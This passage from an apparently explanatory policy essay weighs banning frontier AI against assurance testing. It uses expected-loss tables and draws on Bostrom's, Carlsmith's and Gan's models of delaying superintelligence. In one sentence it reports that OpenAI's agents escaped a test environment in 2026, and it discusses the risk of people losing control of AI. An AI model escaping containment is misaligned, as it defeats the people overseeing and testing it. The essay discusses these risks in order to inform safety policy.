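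| Loss if the ban fails (F) | Calculation | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0/7 | Anything above zero |
| 12 | 2/9 | 22% |
| 20 | 10/17 | 59% |

If F is 12, a government that thinks a ban has a 30% chance of holding should try for it, even though it expects to fail. The expected loss is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 12 = 9.3, compared with 10 under assurance. The government risks 2 to gain 7. If F is 20, it risks 10 to gain 7, and a 30% chance is not nearly enough.

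The quality of assurance matters just as much. Suppose better tests cut A from 10 to 3 while F stays at 12. The required chance that a ban holds is then 9/9, or 100%. Even then, the government would gain nothing by choosing the ban, because the figure would be 3 under either policy.

Someone who says a ban is unlikely to hold has therefore estimated only one of the five quantities. Growing commercial adoption probably lowers p, since it gives AI companies more money for lobbying, and it may raise D. But the claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually mainly affects B. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On that view, a temporary ban is worthwhile if people use the time to make superintelligence less dangerous.

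### Assurance as a fallback

A ban can fail by never becoming law or by collapsing after it does, and the first usually causes a smaller loss. Suppose the government loses 10.5 if the campaign never produces a law and 20 if the ban collapses. If nine in ten failures are of the first kind, the expected loss from failure, F, is 0.9 × 10.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 11.45, and the required chance of success is 17%. A government can reduce the risk of collapse by waiting to impose a ban until enough other countries have agreed to it.

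A government can also keep assurance in place while it seeks a ban. If officials neglect testing because they expect a ban to make it unnecessary, and the ban then collapses, they will have untested systems and nobody trained to examine them. Suppose F is 20 in that case. If companies already have to report their training runs and admit evaluators, officials can return to those rules when the ban collapses, and F might be only 12. The required chance of success then falls from 59% to 22%.

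Better assurance also makes a ban less necessary. If it cuts A to 6 and F to 8, a failed ban still adds 2, but a successful one now saves only 3, so the chance of success needed to justify a ban rises to 40%. Legislators who pass an assurance law might think they have done enough, which could worry supporters of a ban. But opposing testing for that reason would be a large gamble.

The design of the ban affects F too. *AI breakout time* suggests modelling a pause on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year from having a bomb. If a similar rule kept every country a year from a forbidden level of AI and one broke the agreement, the others would have time to respond. Governments would have to keep tightening the rule, because better training methods would shorten the time needed to reach that level.

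### How trying for a ban can backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most would raise F, and some would also increase the harm done by a ban that held.

*A ban could push AI work to less careful places.* Development might go underground, to less cooperative states, or into the armed forces if the ban exempts them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that a ban by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

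The main reply to this objection is that developers who continue during a pause will usually start behind those who stop. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader after a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. He expects progress to slow during a pause, which would lengthen both times. The objection is therefore fairly weak against a joint pause of a year or two if governments control most of the chips, but strong against a ban by one country that is only months ahead of its rivals.

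A pause could create an overhang, which is a build-up of unused potential, such as chips or methods, that could allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards. If a company's computing power doubled every six months and the computation needed for a given result halved every eight, it would end a two-year pause with 16 × 8 = 128 times as much effective computing power as when it began. It could then skip several generations of models that people would otherwise have had time to learn from.

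One reply is that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. Governments could also limit chip production, or raise the legal limit in small steps when the ban ended. But nobody would control the increase if the ban collapsed, so overhang is a bigger worry for a ban that fails than for one that ends as planned.

The extra chips could even help with safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that a company that starts a year late can follow its old development schedule with a smaller share of its computing power. In his example, that power quadruples in the year, so the company needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and could use the rest for safety research. But it would also be tempted to go faster than the old schedule, so a regulator would have to control the pace.

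A ban could concentrate power, which is what worries Carlsmith most. Since no neutral regulator has authority over states, enforcement might depend on a single joint project or one dominant military power. Bostrom warns that the means of enforcing a pause could move the world toward totalitarianism.

Carlsmith replies that unrestricted development can concentrate power too, since the winner of a race might dominate everyone else. Extra time could help countries prepare checks on that power. A treaty could divide oversight among several bodies and give their powers an expiry date. These are good replies for a ban that several countries enforce jointly, but much weaker for one that a single country enforces with its own advanced AI, because that country could ignore the expiry date.

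If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may lose trust in warnings and refuse another pause when one is needed. Even a precaution that works can look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years correcting the date fault known as the millennium bug, and when little went wrong in January 2000, many people decided there had never been a problem.

Governments can reduce this risk by announcing beforehand what evidence would lead them to start or end a pause. People can also lose trust in assurance when an approved system causes a disaster, especially if officials had described the tests as proof of safety.

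*A campaign could provoke a political backlash.* Companies might join forces to play down the danger and cut their safety researchers off from money and influence. AI could become so partisan that no legislature could pass even a modest safety law. Some campaigners might turn violent.

Bostrom accepts that a failed campaign could also do good, for example by leading governments to fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative. That is plausible, because a demand for a ban can make compulsory testing look moderate. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. It would probably depend on whether the campaign offered politicians a measure short of a complete ban.

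All five dangers are more serious for a long ban than for a short one. They are good reasons to ask how a particular ban would fail, but they don't show that F is always high.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Even a ban that works perfectly has a downside. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to potentially fatal surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of a heart condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a safe superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, which a ban would delay.

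His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that they would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

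A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom then lets the risk fall each year as safety research advances. The best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer reduce the risk by enough to make up for the people who would die in that year. In his formula, this happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk.

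Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and the formula gives a wait of about nine years before launch, by which time the risk is 19%. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the wait is about four years and the risk at launch is 3.4%. If research removes only a fiftieth each year, launching immediately is best under the formula, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

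In Bostrom's refinements, people who care less about the distant future, or who dislike risking their lives, should usually wait longer. The old, the sick and the poor should want a shorter wait because they have less to lose. Most of the recommended delays are still under ten years.

Like Grace, he sees a reason to save a pause for later, when researchers would have more advanced systems to study. Under the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", he suggests moving quickly until developers have built the system, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

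If Bostrom is right, a ban on frontier development today would come at the wrong time. But his plan works only if researchers can contain the finished system while they study it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in 2026, even though they were much weaker than superintelligence. The plan also requires the leading developer to stop just when it has the most to lose by stopping. Bostrom admits that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for a voluntary pause.

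*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is not presented as a policy recommendation. An opening note to the online version stresses that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. The paper's largest omission is the interests of people who have not been born yet.

### Carlsmith's break-even figure

Carlsmith objects that Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies nearly the same rate. For a short delay, the lower rate is the right one because it reflects how many people would die. Over several decades, people alive today will grow old and die at a higher rate, so Bostrom's figure of 2.5% becomes more reasonable.

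In the example where research removes a tenth of the risk each year, a death rate of 0.75% would lengthen the best delay from about nine years to about 20. The best delay for an ageing population is probably somewhere between the two.

Carlsmith also considers the survival of civilisation, assuming a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity's future. Even if a safe superintelligence would end ordinary death and these other dangers, he estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks safety researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

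The break-even point in that range depends on whose interests count. Someone who cares only about people alive today needs a cut of about 0.75 points a year to make up for the deaths. About 0.1 points is enough for someone who cares mainly about the many generations who might live later, because the deaths of present people, though terrible, do not end humanity's future.

Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year. It drops by 2 percentage points in the first year, 1.6 in the second, and less each year after that. If we count only present people, further delay stops being worthwhile after five years, when the risk is 3.3%. If we give most weight to future people, it stops being worthwhile after 14 years, when the risk is 0.4%.

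We can use the same two figures to calculate D, the loss from delay, in the model of a ban. For a government that counts only present people, a ten-year ban loses 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 units. For one that mainly counts future people, it loses 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit. With A = 10, B = 2 and F = 12, the first government needs an 80% chance of success before it tries for such a ban and the second needs 22%, so they could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

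But caring about future people doesn't justify waiting for perfect safety. Carlsmith criticises supporters of restraint who demand something close to proof of safety before a ban ends, because humanity remains exposed to other dangers in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

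In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's reliance on life expectancy as well as his omission of future generations. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for a substantial risk that everyone dies, so a calculation based on life expectancy doesn't represent what they want. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

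This is a strong objection to letting a few companies apply Bostrom's formula on everyone's behalf. But a vote could go either way. People with terminal illnesses might have good reason to vote against a delay, and a ban would bind them without their consent too.

A ban could also last longer than anyone intended. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month suspension for its oldest reactors, and most of them never restarted. But biologists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 resumed them under safety rules soon afterwards. Bostrom fears that an AI pause could become permanent in practice. An expiry date would reduce that risk, but developers would then know how long they had to wait before racing again.

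### Whether researchers would use the time well

A delay is worth little if nobody uses it to learn how to make AI safer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines what a company and a regulator can achieve when they don't know how productive safety research will be.

He models the transition from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. Following the AI Futures Project's judgements, he assumes this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI. He then considers a company that devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year before following the same development path. In his example, this cuts the risk to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as he assumes in his central case.

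This leaves customers without service for two and a half years and cuts the value of what they receive over five years by 13%. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in his central case, seven and a half months of research would be enough to keep the danger within his limit, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value. If it is less than 57% as productive as that, no plan can both keep the danger within the limit and finish at most a year late.

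These figures follow from a set of guesses. Gan notes that other forecasters and surveys put the risk far below 75%. He also assumes that the company obeys the rule, and he leaves rivals out of the model, so his results can inform estimates of B and D but not p.

They also suggest that governments should care what companies do with their chips during a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* mentions making companies use all their computing power to run existing models. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, and customers would like it. But in Gan's model, safety knowledge then grows at half its usual speed. If the chips freed from capability research went to safety research instead, safety knowledge would grow at more than twice its usual speed. A pause designed to serve customers could therefore improve safety much less than a pause of the same length designed for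 safety research.

### Three different targets

A government can set different rules for different kinds of AI. The table below covers an office assistant that drafts emails, a system that selects job applicants, and a training run meant to produce a system better than human researchers. The figures are again invented, and their units differ from row to row, so only the last column can be compared across rows.

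| Target | Loss under assurance (A) | Loss from AI if the ban holds (B) | Cost of delay (D) | Loss if the ban fails (F) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | No chance is enough |
| Hiring system | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 33% |
| System meant to exceed human researchers | 10 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 22% |

An office assistant can invent a fact or send a confidential file to the wrong person. These mistakes can be serious, but companies can usually correct them and learn from them. Banning the assistant would take a useful tool away from millions of people. The ban would be bad policy even if everyone obeyed it, so the case against it doesn't depend on whether adoption is inevitable.

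The choice is closer for the hiring system. It could unfairly reject thousands of people before anyone noticed, and a rejected applicant may never know why. But testers can send it pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, and a regulator can order an employer to stop using it. Employers would lose less from a ban on it than from a ban on the office assistant, because they could go back to human recruiters. A ban would not end discrimination, because human recruiters discriminate too, which is why B is 1 in the table.

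Whether to ban the hiring system depends largely on how good the tests are. If they reduce the loss under assurance from 4 to 2.5, assurance is better than even a ban that is certain to hold, which has a loss of 3. A government could also ban one feature, such as guessing applicants' emotions from their faces, and test the rest. It wouldn't need an agreement with China, since it can enforce employment law against employers in its own country.

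Assurance is weakest for the system meant to exceed human researchers, because tests can't yet establish its goals and a failure might be irreversible. A ban on training it would leave the office assistant and the hiring system available, so delay would mainly hold back future discoveries rather than services people already use. The loss from delay could still be large, as Bostrom argues. A conditional prohibition might reduce it by letting development resume once the evidence was good enough.

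The evidence that AI is hard to stop is strongest for office assistants, which very few people want to ban, and much weaker for large training runs, which most supporters of a ban want to stop. A government could reasonably leave office assistants to ordinary law, require assurance for the second target in the table, and seek an international ban on large training runs.

### If catastrophic risk is negligible

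Some people think AI has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. For them, the loss under assurance might be 0.5 even for the system meant to exceed human researchers, while the loss from delaying its benefits is 1. They should oppose a ban even if it were certain to hold. They would probably want ordinary product tests, and perhaps stricter ones for uses such as hiring. They don't need to argue that AI is inevitable, because they object that a ban would prevent something good.

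Someone else might expect a loss of 50 under assurance and 20 under a ban that holds. If delay adds 1 and a failed attempt brings the total loss to 52, a ban needs only about a 6% chance of success to be worth attempting. She should therefore favour a ban even if it will probably fail, and pointing out the odds is unlikely to change her mind.

The forecast matters most to people between these two positions. With the original figures and F = 12, someone who thinks a ban has a 15% chance of holding should prefer assurance, and someone who thinks it has a 30% chance should try for the ban. Evidence about chip supplies, inspections and US-China relations could move a reasonable person from one estimate to the other, but the number of firms that pay for chatbots should affect the estimate much less.
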